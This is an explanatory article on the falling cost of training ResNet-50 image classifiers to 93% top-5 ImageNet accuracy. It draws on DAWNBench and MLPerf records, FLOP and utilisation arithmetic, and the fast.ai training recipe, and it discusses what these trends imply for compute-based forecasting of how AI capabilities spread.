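# The falling cost of training ImageNet classifiers and its use in compute-based AI forecasting

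## What a training-cost curve measures

Renting enough computing power to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost $1,112.60 in 2017 and $4.59 in 2021, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*, an annual statistical survey of AI from Stanford University. Writers on AI policy quote these prices to answer the broader question of how long it takes, once somebody has paid to reach a given level of AI performance, until almost anyone can afford it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) opens with the two prices, then examines what falling costs mean for the spread of AI capabilities, including dangerous ones.

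A training-cost curve plots the lowest known cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance against the date. Interpreting the curve correctly requires knowing what that level of performance is, what the cost includes, and what raises or lowers it.

### The fixed result: 93% on ImageNet

ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs, which workers hired online sorted under about 20,000 nouns. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories, and "accuracy on ImageNet" nearly always refers to this smaller task. A program learns from about 1.28 million labelled images and then labels images it has not seen.

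Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several objects. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. A program that answers "apple" has hardly made a mistake. The organisers therefore let each program make five guesses per image and counted the image as correct if any of them matched the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share of test images that are correct by this rule. Top-1 accuracy counts only the first guess, and a network that scores about 93% on top-5 scores about 76% on top-1. The 93% in the famous pair of prices is a top-5 figure, though people often quote it without saying so.

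The cost curve starts in 2017 with 93% accuracy, a result that was already about three years old. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the contest's winning top-5 error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, so the 2014 winner had already beaten the 7% error that 93% accuracy represents. Contest entries often pooled several networks, so the comparison with a single network is loose. The 2017 starting point was also somewhat less accurate than the usual human baseline, an error of 5.1%. According to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021), that baseline comes from one Stanford graduate student who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. The curve omits the cost of reaching 93% when that result was new, which is the cost that matters most for measuring how quickly a new capability gets cheap.

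### The network and the training run

Nearly everyone who competed on this price trained the same neural network, ResNet-50. It passes an image through 50 layers, which do arithmetic with about 25 million adjustable numbers called parameters. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) to fix an odd problem in which adding layers to an ordinary network made it less accurate. Their 18-layer network had a top-1 error of 27.9%, but the error rose to 28.5% with 34 layers. They added shortcuts that carry the input of a block of layers past the block and add it to the output, so the block only has to learn a correction. This reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.0%. Much deeper versions won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

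The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, became the standard for practical reasons. It needs 3.8 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, about a fifth of what the older VGG-19 network needs, and *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020) attributes its popularity to its balance of accuracy and computation. It is also a good test of hardware because chips training it together spend proportionately more time calculating and less time exchanging parameters than they would with AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner. ResNet-50 has fewer than half of AlexNet's parameters but does 5.6 times the computation, according to *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (2018).

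A training run starts from random parameters. The computer takes a batch of images (256 in the original recipe), compares the network's predictions with the labels, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. One pass through the whole training set is called an epoch, and here it takes about 5,000 of these updates. The standard recipe for ResNet-50 runs for 90 epochs, so the network processes about 115 million images, counting repeats.

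### From operations to dollars

The unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. The cost then follows from an identity:

**dollars = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation) × price per chip-second**

A chip's peak speed is its theoretical maximum number of operations per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a training run achieves, which is always below one because processors sit idle while they wait for data from memory or other chips. Dividing the number of operations in the run by the achieved speed per chip gives chip-seconds, and multiplying those by the rental price per chip-second gives the cost.

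Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, name four factors that a dollar figure for training combines, each of which affects a different term in the identity. Better algorithms reduce the training FLOP, better chips raise the peak speed, engineering effort raises utilisation, and competition and modernisation among cloud providers lower the price per chip-second. Price-performance, the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, combines the last three, although published trends often use peak speed and so leave out utilisation.

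*ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) multiplies 90 epochs by 1.28 million images by 7.72 billion operations per image to get roughly 10^18 FLOP for a 90-epoch run. That is probably too low, because the 7.72 billion seems to cover only the forward pass, in which the network makes its guess. It is almost exactly twice the 3.8 billion multiply-and-add steps that He and colleagues counted, as one would expect for a forward pass if each step counts as two operations. Training also needs a backward pass to assign the error to parameters, and the usual rule of thumb is that this takes twice as much work as the forward pass. Including it brings the total to about 23 billion FLOP per image and 2.7 × 10^18 for the whole run. Papers use "FLOPs" for all of these counts, so two published figures for the same network can differ by a factor of six and both be correct.

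Yang You and colleagues put the time for such a run at 14 days on one Nvidia M40, a data-centre chip of the period. Fourteen days is 1.21 million seconds, so the chip achieved about 2.2 trillion FLOP per second. This rate is the chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation. If the peak were 7 trillion FLOP per second, utilisation would be a little under a third. At an assumed rent of $1 an hour, the 336 hours would cost $336.

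Newer chips lower the cost of training even when the recipe stays the same. *Stop Wasting My Time!* (2022) reports about 26 minutes per epoch for ResNet-50 on a machine with four RTX 3090s, Nvidia cards sold mainly for gaming. Ninety epochs take 39 hours, or 156 chip-hours, which cost $156 at the same assumed price of $1 per chip-hour. Training still takes 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP, but each chip works about twice as fast.

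In this identity, a miscount of FLOP doesn't change the total cost, because it is offset by a proportional error in utilisation. If the true count were 10^18 after all, the M40's utilisation would be a third of the earlier value and the bill would still be $336. But the miscount can badly distort any attempt to divide the credit for a price fall between algorithms and hardware.

A curve of lowest training cost and a curve of shortest training time record different runs. In March 2020, a team at Alibaba Cloud entered two ResNet-50 runs in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*, the public contest behind the early part of the cost record. Both runs used the same type of machine and the same software. The run on one machine cost $7.43, and the run on sixteen cost $14.42. Matching details suggest that the sixteen-machine run is also the one that tops the speed table, at 2 minutes 38 seconds. If so, each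 machine rented for about $20.50 an hour, and the single-machine run took about 22 minutes. Sixteen machines therefore finished roughly eight times sooner for nearly twice the money. Some of the extra cost presumably came from lower utilisation, since machines working together have to keep exchanging results, and some may have come from additional epochs.

### What the price leaves out

The contest rule counts only the cost of the public cloud instances used to train one model to 93% accuracy. The $1,112.60 and the $4.59 each cover a single successful run by someone who already knew which network to train, for how long and with what settings. They exclude what other people had spent to find that out. For example, before settling on their training settings, Hernandez and Brown tried three starting learning rates (which control the size of each adjustment to the network) and three rates of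 decay on a smaller network, which makes nine runs if they tried every combination. The price also omits salaries, the labelling of the 1.28 million images, and the cost of using the finished classifier, which Stanford DAWN tracked in a separate table.

These omissions are much bigger in absolute terms for the largest models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, the two most expensive publicly announced runs at the time. These estimates cover electricity and the hardware's purchase cost, amortized over the final training run. They exclude research staff, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes as a substantial and growing part of the cost of AI development.

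The $4.59 is the cost of repeating a known result. Achieving that result for the first time would have involved a different and larger cost, which this type of curve does not include.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The ImageNet prices measure the cost of reproducing a fixed result, which falls as methods improve and chips get cheaper. GPT-4's $40 million belongs to a different series, the cost of each year's largest training run, which has risen because frontier developers spend more each time to improve on the last result. Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018.

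The identity accounts for both the falling costs in the first series and the rising costs in the second. Training FLOP fall in the first, while in the second developers increase them faster than price-performance improves. Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a doubling of compute in the largest runs about every six months since 2010, or a factor of four a year. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* reports that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much as the year before. Spending should therefore grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year (4 divided by 1.4). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites an estimate of 2.4, with a range of 2.0 to 2.9. The periods differ, so the agreement is only rough.

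### Halving times and yearly factors

Researchers usually state these trends as a halving time, the time it takes for the cost or compute needed for a fixed result to fall by half. A halving time of *h* months means a yearly reduction by a factor of 2^(12/*h*). Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months for AlexNet-level accuracy, which is a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.7, per year. Pilz and colleagues cite nine months for image recognition between 2012 and 2022, which is a factor of about 2.5 per year. The difference is modest over one year but compounds quickly after that.

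| Halving time | Fall per year | Fall over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 16 months | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 40 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 256 times |

The drop from $1,112.60 to $4.59 is about 242-fold, close to the bottom row.

The yearly factors of two independent improvements multiply. If hardware halves the cost of computation every 24 months and algorithms halve the required compute every nine months, a fixed result becomes about 3.6 times cheaper each year. Its cost halves about every six and a half months. Averaging the two halving times would give 16.5 months, about two and a half times the correct figure.

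### Forecasting from compute

Compute-based forecasting uses trends in spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute a method needs for a fixed result) to predict when a capability will arrive or who will be able to afford it. To predict arrival, a forecaster guesses how much compute the capability requires and estimates when the largest training runs will reach that amount. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* provides the spending trend. It fits the cost of final training runs from 2009 to 2022 and extends the line to estimate when the most expensive run will pass $233 billion, about 1% of American GDP in 2021. To predict access, a forecaster starts with a result's current cost and counts the halvings needed to bring it within a given budget. A $1 million result needs ten halvings to fit a budget of $1,000, which takes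 seven and a half years at nine months per halving and more than thirteen years at sixteen. Both estimates assume that the cost will halve ten more times at its past rate, but the ImageNet price record contains about eight halvings.

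## The dollar record for ImageNet

The price record starts with DAWNBench, which Stanford's DAWN research group opened in October 2017. It compared the time and money needed to train a model to a set accuracy, while most benchmarks then compared models on accuracy alone. Entrants chose their own network, software and machines. An entry's cost-to-accuracy was the price of renting cloud machines for one training run that reached at least 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which are held out from training to test models.

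Submissions to Stanford DAWN's *ImageNet Training* table ended on 27 March 2020. The full table lists 27 entries, 17 with a price and ten with only a time. Those without a price include Google's runs on parts of a TPU pod, a large cluster of the company's own AI chips.

Every row below shows the lowest price at the time, except the one for fast.ai, a small non-profit lab that teaches deep learning. The last row comes from a different contest, MLPerf.

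| Date | Price | Time | Network | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $1,112.64 | 10 days 4 h | ResNet-152 | 8 Nvidia K80s, Amazon |
| January 2018 | $358.22 | 14 h 38 min | ResNet-50 | 8 Nvidia V100s, Amazon |
| March 2018 | $82.07 | 12 h 27 min | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU |
| April 2018 (fast.ai) | $72.40, or about $25 at spot prices | 2 h 57 min | ResNet-50 | 8 Nvidia V100s, Amazon |
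| April 2018 | $49.30 | 7 h 29 min | AmoebaNet-D | Google Cloud TPU |
| September 2018 | $12.60 | 2 h 45 min | ResNet-50 | Google Cloud TPU |
| March 2020 | $7.43 | 22 min | ResNet-50 | 8 Nvidia V100s, Alibaba |
| 2021 (MLPerf) | $4.59 | not stated | ResNet-50 | not stated |

### Two prices for one run

The fast.ai entry has two prices because the team counted the discounted rate it paid for its machines, while the organisers counted the standard rate. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes how Howard and a group of students decided to enter ten days before the first round closed. They rented spot instances, which are spare machines that a cloud provider can take back at short notice, for about a third of the standard hourly rate, known as the on-demand rate. DAWNBench priced every run at the on-demand rate, which brought the entry to $72.40 and put it third in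 Stanford DAWN's final standings for that round.

Howard objected that spot prices were stable in practice and that people training models of this kind should use them. He may well be right about what a careful buyer pays, but a cost curve needs the same type of price at both ends. The fall from $1,112.64 on demand to $25 at spot prices is 45-fold, and a factor of about three comes from switching to spot pricing.

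### How the 2021 price joins the series

DAWNBench had closed by 2021, so Deepak Narayanan, one of its creators, collected the later costs by hand from MLPerf entries, according to the appendix to the AI Index's 2022 edition. MLPerf is the industry contest that the DAWN group helped create as a successor. Its entrants train a common network and compete only on time, so calculating an entry's cost requires multiplying its chip-hours by an hourly rate. The appendix does not identify the entry behind the $4.59 figure or give the hourly rate.

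An earlier estimate suggests how such a price may have been calculated. Stanford DAWN's *How do MLPerf v0.7 entries compare on cost?* (August 2020) priced that summer's MLPerf entries largely at Google Cloud's on-demand rates. It assumed $1.25 an hour for a TPU v3, $2.48 for the smaller-memory version of the V100, and $6 for Nvidia's new A100. Google was not yet renting out the A100, so that rate was an extrapolation from the prices of complete servers. The estimate left out ordinary processors, storage and networking and counted only the AI chips, whereas a DAWNBench price covered the whole machine. If Narayanan used the same method for 2021, part of the drop from $7.43 to $4.59 comes from the change in accounting.

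The accuracy targets in DAWNBench and MLPerf are nearly the same, though the prices match less well. Databricks' *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* describes an MLPerf entry that reached 75.9% top-1 accuracy. In *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, Petrik (2018) reports that one of Google's DAWNBench entries, with 93.03% top-5 accuracy, reached 76.01% top-1 accuracy.

The $4.59 figure is hard to reproduce from a known run. According to Databricks, Nvidia's own MLPerf entry took 28.7 minutes on eight A100s, or 3.8 chip-hours. That run would cost $23 at $6 per chip-hour, and would cost $4.59 only if an A100 rented for $1.20 an hour. Presumably Narayanan used a different entry, a cheaper chip or a much lower rate. The figure is usable only as a rough endpoint.

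### The starting price

The first drop in the record partly reflects a switch to a smaller network. Stanford DAWN started the contest in October 2017 with two entries, one costing $1,112.64 and the other, on a machine with four Nvidia M60s, costing $2,323.39. Both trained ResNet-152, which is deeper than ResNet-50 and can exceed the accuracy the contest required; another team's ResNet-152 reached 93.94% that December.

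The hourly rates behind the two prices also seem to be mixed up. Dividing price by time gives $4.56 an hour for the machine with eight K80s and $7.20 for the one with four M60s. In DAWNBench's question-answering contest, Stanford DAWN lists a run of 7 hours 38 minutes on an Amazon machine with a single K80 at $6.87, or $0.90 an hour. Eight K80s at this rate would cost $7.20 an hour, the same as the rate for the M60 machine.

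Either the hardware descriptions of the two runs or their hourly rates appear to have been swapped. If the descriptions were swapped, the published prices are correct. If the rates were swapped, the K80 run cost about $1,757 and the M60 run about $1,471, so the record should start at $1,471 and every multiple calculated from $1,112.64 is about a quarter too low. Petrik also gives the cheaper run's time as 10 days, 10 hours and 42 minutes, which combines the days of one run with the hours and minutes of the other.

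A bigger problem is that $1,112.64 may never have been close to the lowest price available. Petrik describes the software of the first entries as reasonably optimised and their hardware as state of the art. Yet within three months a team using V100s had cut the price by two-thirds, and by April 2018 Google had cut it to less than a twentieth of the original. A cost curve shows the lowest *known* cost, and few people have looked for a low one when a contest has just opened. Some of the first year's fall probably reflects savings that a determined team could already have achieved in 2017.

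### Conflicting multiples

Several different figures for the size of the fall are in circulation. Most of them are correct divisions of different pairs of prices.

Hernandez and Brown calculate that the training cost fell by a factor of 184, dividing $2,323.39, the more expensive of the two October 2017 entries, by $12.60. A curve of lowest costs should start from the cheaper entry, which gives a factor of 88. DAWNBench dates the $12.60 entry to September 2018, but Hernandez and Brown date it to 2017, which would mean the whole fall took less than three months.

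The AI Index's 2021 edition reports that the cost fell by a factor of around 150, from $1,112.64 to $7.43. The 2022 edition extends the series to $4.59 and reports a factor of 223, but $1,112.64 divided by $4.59 is 242. The error probably comes from rounding $4.59 to $5, which gives 223. The AI Index also describes the whole 2022 chart as the lowest yearly cost on MLPerf's ImageNet task, although the chart starts in 2017 and MLPerf began in December 2018.

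The summary of the same edition, Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022), makes the fall sound much smaller. It highlights a 63.6% decrease in cost since 2018, from $12.60 to $4.59, or a factor of 2.7. That figure is correct for those three years, but a reader who sees only the summary would miss the fall of more than 99% over four years that the chart correctly shows.

### One fast year, then a slow decline

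Those two impressions differ because of when the cost fell. The rates below are calculated from the prices in the record, and those ending in 2021 are approximate because the AI Index gives only the year.

| Period | Fall | Equivalent yearly rate | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to September 2018 | 88 times | about 130 times | 1.7 months |
| September 2018 to March 2020 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times | 2 years |
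| March 2020 to 2021 | 1.6 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times | about 2 years |
| Whole period | 242 times | about 4 times | 6 months |

The price halved about eight times over the whole period, and six and a half of those halvings came in the first eleven months. The average rate, a fourfold fall each year, therefore doesn't describe any part of the record. A steady decline at that rate would have reached $316 by September 2018, 25 times the actual price. Applying the same rate from September 2018 onwards would have given a price of between 15 and 27 cents in 2021, too low by a factor of at least 17. VentureBeat's *ARK Invest* reports an investment firm's estimate of an even steeper fall, tenfold a year from 2017 to 2019, but the DAWNBench table has no new low in 2019.

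The slow rate already appears within DAWNBench between 2018 and 2020, so it isn't a result of joining DAWNBench to MLPerf. It is also close to the general decline in the cost of computation, which the AI Index later estimated at 30% a year. This is consistent with most of the easy savings having been made by late 2018 and the rest coming from cheaper hardware, but three data points can't establish that.

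Fewer people may also have been trying to train cheaply, which would have flattened the record even if much lower prices were possible. After September 2018, DAWNBench received only five more entries with a price, and the $12.60 record stood for 18 months. MLPerf's first results came out in December 2018, and companies with large clusters now had a contest that rewarded them for speed.

### Why faster was not cheaper

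Training time fell by a factor of about 64,000, from over ten days in October 2017 to 2 minutes 38 seconds in DAWNBench in March 2020 and 13.8 seconds in MLPerf in 2021. Cost fell by a factor of 242. The difference comes mostly from later runs using more chips.

Doubling the number of chips at best halves the training time and leaves the cost unchanged. Usually the cost rises, because the chips have to be coordinated. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, likewise says that adding machines can shorten a job but does not reduce its total cost.

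The chip-hours in this table are the number of chips multiplied by the time. The MLPerf entries used several kinds of chip, so their chip-hours are only loosely comparable.

| Date and contest | Time | Chips | Chip-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018, DAWNBench | 29 min 43 s | 32 V100s | 16 | $48.48 |
| September 2018, DAWNBench | 18 min 53 s | 64 V100s | 20 | $61.63 |
| September 2018, DAWNBench | 18 min 6 s | 128 V100s | 39 | $118.07 |
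| December 2018, MLPerf | 6.2 min | 640 | 66 | none |
| June 2019, MLPerf | 1.3 min | 1,024 | 22 | none |
| March 2020, DAWNBench | 2 min 38 s | 128 V100s | 6 | $14.42 |
| July 2020, MLPerf | 47 s | 4,096 | 53 | none |

The first three rows are the clearest case because much the same team (Howard, Andrew Shaw and Yaroslav Bulatov) made all three entries in one month. Going from 32 to 64 chips saved about eleven minutes and cost an extra $13. Going from 64 to 128 saved 47 seconds and cost another $56. The software versions differ slightly, so coordination between chips doesn't account for all of the added cost, but the upward trend is clear. An entry from August 2019 used four gaming cards and took 12 hours 40 minutes. It cost $19.00, less than a sixth of the price of the 18-minute run.

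The March 2020 row shows that training can become both faster and cheaper when it is more efficient. Alibaba Cloud used 128 V100s, as the fast.ai group had, but finished in about one-seventh of the time. However, Alibaba's run on eight V100s cost half as much as its run on 128.

The fastest MLPerf runs would be expensive at list prices. If the 4,096 chips in the 47-second run were TPU v3s, the run would have cost about $67 at the $1.25 per chip-hour that Stanford DAWN assumed, nine times the DAWNBench record of that March. The same arithmetic suggests that the two famous figures for 2021, $4.59 and 13.8 seconds, belong to different runs. At that rate, $4.59 pays for 13.8 seconds on about 960 chips, and the previous year's fastest run used more than four times as many.

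The time record reflects who owns a large cluster more than what training costs. According to the AI Index, the top systems across all MLPerf tasks used an average of 1,785 chips by the end of 2021, while the average entry used 337.

### Prices since 2021

Later dollar figures are higher than $4.59, mostly because they are what an ordinary customer would pay. The documentation for *Composer*, MosaicML's library of methods for faster training, gives $40 and 1.2 hours for training ResNet-50 on Amazon's cloud to 76.6% top-1 accuracy, a slightly harder target than MLPerf's. The same job with standard PyTorch took 3.8 hours and cost $116. The $116 is about 25 times the 2021 record and probably nearer to what a competent user who had not studied the contest entries would have spent.

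Other work reports savings in training time but gives no dollar figures. *FFCV* (Leclerc, 2023) presents software that feeds images to the chips faster, so they sit idle less. Across a range of ResNet-50 models, the software matched the accuracy of the best alternatives in half the time, which should roughly halve the cost of training on the same rented hardware.

A more recent price has to be calculated. The MLPerf recipe that Databricks describes took 23.8 minutes on eight A100s, or 3.17 chip-hours. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) uses a rental price of $4.05 an hour for one A100 in its own cost estimate. At that rate, the Databricks run would cost $12.85, almost the same as Google's entry of September 2018. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost $6.35. It would match the 2021 price of $4.59 only at $1.45 an hour.

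In 2026, a team that combined the best known recipe with a current chip could probably get well below this estimate of $12.85. The estimate uses an A100, which is several years old, and a recipe that nobody tuned for cost. Alibaba's $7.43 run needed only 2.9 chip-hours on the older V100.

Projections from the curve depend heavily on the assumed rate of decline. Starting from $4.59 in 2021, a decline of 1.4 times a year leads to about 85 cents in 2026, while the four-year average rate leads to about half a cent. At $1 an hour, half a cent rents one chip for 18 seconds. The Databricks recipe needs more than three hours of A100 time, so the chip and the recipe together would have to improve by a factor of more than 600 to reach half a cent, but by a factor of less than four to reach 85 cents.

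## What made the ImageNet run cheaper

Most of the fall in the cost of ImageNet training came from better use of chips that teams could already rent. The DAWNBench entries allow a fairly direct check of this, because several teams rented the same type of machine on different dates. The table below takes its prices and times from Stanford DAWN's list of entries, and dividing price by time gives the hourly rent.

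| Period | Machine | Training time | Hourly rent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 to January 2018 | 8 K80s, then 8 V100s | 16.7 times shorter | 5.4 times higher | 3.1 times lower |
| January to April 2018 | 8 V100s | 4.9 times shorter | unchanged | 4.9 times lower |
| April 2018 to March 2020 | 8 V100s | 8.2 times shorter | 1.2 times lower | 9.7 times lower |
| March to September 2018 | Google Cloud TPU | 4.5 times shorter | 1.4 times lower | 6.5 times lower |

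Across the first three rows, the cost fell 150-fold, from $1,112.64 to $7.43. Of this, a 48-fold fall came after January 2018, on machines that all had eight V100s. Lower rental prices explain a factor of 1.2 of that 48-fold fall, and shorter training explains a factor of 41.

The new chips in the first row saved little money by themselves. The V100 machine finished in a seventeenth of the time, but it trained a smaller network, ResNet-50, which needs 3.8 billion multiply-and-add steps per image compared with 11.3 billion for ResNet-152. If both runs processed the same number of images, the V100s calculated about 5.6 times as fast at 5.4 times the hourly rate, and nearly all of the saving came from the smaller network. The hourly rates of the two 2017 entries may have been swapped, in which case the V100 machine did about 1.65 times as much computation per dollar.

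### Higher utilisation and fewer operations

A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion half-precision operations per second, and the standard 90-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 takes about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. If the January 2018 entry followed that recipe, its eight chips averaged 6.4 trillion operations per second each, about 5% of peak, which left later teams plenty of room to speed up training on the same machine.

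Higher utilisation can't explain the whole speed-up, though. Alibaba's eight V100s finished in 21 minutes 38 seconds in March 2020. Even at peak speed, they could have done only 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP in that time, less than half of what the standard recipe takes, so Alibaba's team must have cut the calculation too. If we assume utilisation was 50%, the 41-fold speed-up comes from a tenfold rise in utilisation and a fourfold cut in FLOP.

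Google's TPU entries support the same conclusion. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang et al., 2018), written by the contest's organisers, reports a utilisation of 45% for ResNet-50 on a TPU. If that figure applies to Google's run of April 2018, which took 8 hours 53 minutes, even perfect utilisation would have shortened the run only to four hours. In September Google needed just 2 hours 45 minutes, so it must have reduced the number of operations as well. By then Google had also cut the rent from about $6.60 an hour to $4.60, which took 30% off the price without any technical improvement.

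Some gains in utilisation required almost no work from the people training the network. Petrik reports that Google's run became 1.4 times faster, on the same chip and with the same network, when the team upgraded TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, from version 1.7 to 1.8. Other entries used faster programs for loading images or for passing results between chips.

Memory traffic is another common cause of idle time. ResNet-50 repeatedly rescales the outputs of a layer and then replaces every negative number with zero. Simple software writes each rescaled number to memory, then reads it back and writes the final value. Coleman and colleagues explain that merging the two steps keeps the intermediate number on the chip, which avoids the extra write and read. The chip does the same number of useful operations but spends less time waiting for data.

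### The fast.ai recipe

The team behind fast.ai's April 2018 entry first tried super-convergence. This method slowly raises the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, and reduces momentum, the influence of earlier adjustments on the current one. It then lowers the learning rate towards the end of training. Howard cites a finding by Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory that this can train networks five to ten times faster. It worked well for the team on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. On ImageNet, the very high learning rates kept the network's accuracy below 93%. They had also kept Smith's own network below the accuracy other researchers reached.

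The team used progressive resizing, which trains on small images first and larger ones later. The first epochs used images 128 pixels on a side instead of the usual 224. These images have about a third as many pixels, and computation in this type of network grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels, so each early epoch needed about a third of the usual FLOP. The network can learn roughly what a dog looks like from small images, but it needs more detail to tell similar breeds apart. The last epochs used 288-pixel images, which take about 1.65 times the usual computation but raised the final accuracy. Howard adds that training on several sizes also helped the network with images it had not trained on.

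Half-precision arithmetic stores each number in 16 bits, half the usual 32. The V100 has circuits called tensor cores that multiply 16-bit numbers very quickly, but a program that uses only 32-bit numbers doesn't use them. Rounding to 16 bits can disrupt training, and few people had made half-precision training work. Nvidia had published a working example for ImageNet, and Andrew Shaw, a member of the team, built it into fast.ai's software.

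Howard doesn't say how much image size and precision each saved. The closest comparison is with the January 2018 entry, which took 4.9 times as long on the same machine. A different team produced that entry using different software, so the factor of 4.9 includes the effects of every difference between the two runs.

*Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018), a follow-up four months later, gives some separate figures. Howard, Shaw and Yaroslav Bulatov spread the training over 128 V100s and changed the recipe again. Networks are usually tested on a square cut from the centre of each photograph. The team used the whole rectangle instead, and reached 93% accuracy with a 23% speed-up. Much of that saving seems to come from the test procedure, since a network classifies more photographs correctly when the edges are included, so training can stop earlier.

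The team also stopped applying weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, to the layers that rescale outputs, and this saved another couple of epochs. Larger batches in the middle of training made better use of the chips' memory and reduced network delays between machines. The August recipe kept the rising learning rate in a milder form, as a gradual warm-up at the start.

### What a chip-hour costs

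The last part of fast.ai's saving came from spot machines, which lower the price per chip-second without changing the other terms in the identity. Howard says the 18-minute run cost around $40, including the time to set up the machines, while the contest's table gives $118.07. Slides from a talk on the project, NVIDIA's *ImageNet in 18 minutes using public cloud*, list a 66% spot discount, which fits the two prices.

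Owning the hardware could make a bigger difference. In December 2018, when the cloud record was $12.60, Nvidia's Ian Buck estimated that training ResNet-50 on one of the company's workstations cost a little over $6, according to HPCwire's *Nvidia Leads in First MLPerf Benchmarking Round* (2018). Buck valued the machine at roughly $1.50 an hour over four years. That is about 38 cents an hour for each of its four V100s, an eighth of Amazon's on-demand rate of $3.06.

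The seller made that estimate, and it seems to assume that the machine runs constantly for four years. A laboratory that used it half the time would pay twice as much per run. Even so, the hourly price of the same chip in the same year varied by a factor of up to eight depending on the terms of payment, which is more than chip price-performance improves in five years at the usual rate.

### How the savings interact

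Coleman and colleagues sort the improvements into those that shorten each training step, such as faster chips or lower precision, and those that reduce the number of steps needed to reach the target. The two can conflict, because larger batches keep more chips busy but may make the network need more epochs or never reach 93%.

The organisers tested the techniques used in the fast CIFAR-10 entry, which trained on a single V100, to see what each contributed. They started with the same kind of network on an older P100 chip, added the techniques one by one, and then switched each off individually. Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* lists the main techniques as half-precision circuits, software that supports them, learning rates that rise and fall, and large batches with a warm-up.

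The savings from different training techniques depend on each other, so a technique's measured share changes with what else is already in place. Coleman and colleagues found that all of the techniques together made training 3.14 times faster, and that switching off a single one made it up to 2.91 times slower. If the savings were independent, that would leave a factor of only 1.08 for all the other techniques combined, but every technique gave a significant speed-up. They tested this only on CIFAR-10, but the same problem affects any attempt to attribute fixed percentages of the fall in ImageNet training costs to chips, software and recipe.

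### Whether the cheap networks were worse

A network trained only to reach a contest's target might do well on the contest's images and poorly on others. To test for this, Coleman and colleagues collected 2,864 new photographs from Flickr, covering 886 of the 1,000 categories. A standard ResNet-50, trained without optimizing for speed, scored 92.2% top-5 accuracy on them. The fast.ai network scored 91.9% and Google's ResNet-50 scored 92.6%. The fast.ai network got about nine fewer photographs right than the standard one, too small a difference to show that it was worse.

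They also tested whether the fast.ai network was a good starting point for other tasks by retraining only its last layer. It did about as well as the standard network at telling cats from dogs and at identifying butterflies, but 1.87% worse on a harder set of 200 bird species. Cheaper training therefore produced a nearly equivalent network, at least for ResNet-50. AmoebaNet-D, which Google found by automated search, scored 91.3% on the Flickr photographs, about a point below the standard ResNet-50.

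### Why the dollar and FLOP figures don't divide

Hernandez and Brown report the 184-fold fall in dollar cost alongside a tenfold fall in the FLOP needed to reach ResNet-50-level performance. The two figures describe different training runs, so their ratio, about 18, isn't a reliable measure of the combined effect of better chips, lower rental prices and higher utilisation.

The tenfold saving in FLOP comes from newer network designs. The contest's cheapest runs benefited little from them, because most of the runs still trained ResNet-50. These runs instead saved FLOP by using smaller images and training for less time, while Hernandez and Brown mostly kept to standard training settings. Each figure therefore includes savings that the other leaves out.

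A team could try to get both kinds of saving by training a newer network with a fast recipe, but cost does not always fall in proportion to FLOP. According to Petrik, AmoebaNet-D was only 1.19 times cheaper to train than ResNet-50 on the same TPU. Coleman and colleagues measured utilisation at 31% for AmoebaNet-D and 45% for ResNet-50. Multiplying each run's time by its utilisation suggests that AmoebaNet-D needed about 1.7 times fewer operations, but the chip ran it less efficiently, which offset most of that saving.

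### The long-run trend in hardware

The AI Index reports that hardware costs have fallen by an average of 30% a year, equal to a 1.4-fold yearly gain in price-performance. Its figures for four Nvidia data-centre chips show that the gain varies widely from one chip generation to the next.

| Chip | Year | FLOP per second per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 1.3 billion |
| V100 | 2017 | 6.7 billion |
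| A100 | 2020 | 13 billion |
| H100 | 2022 | 22 billion |

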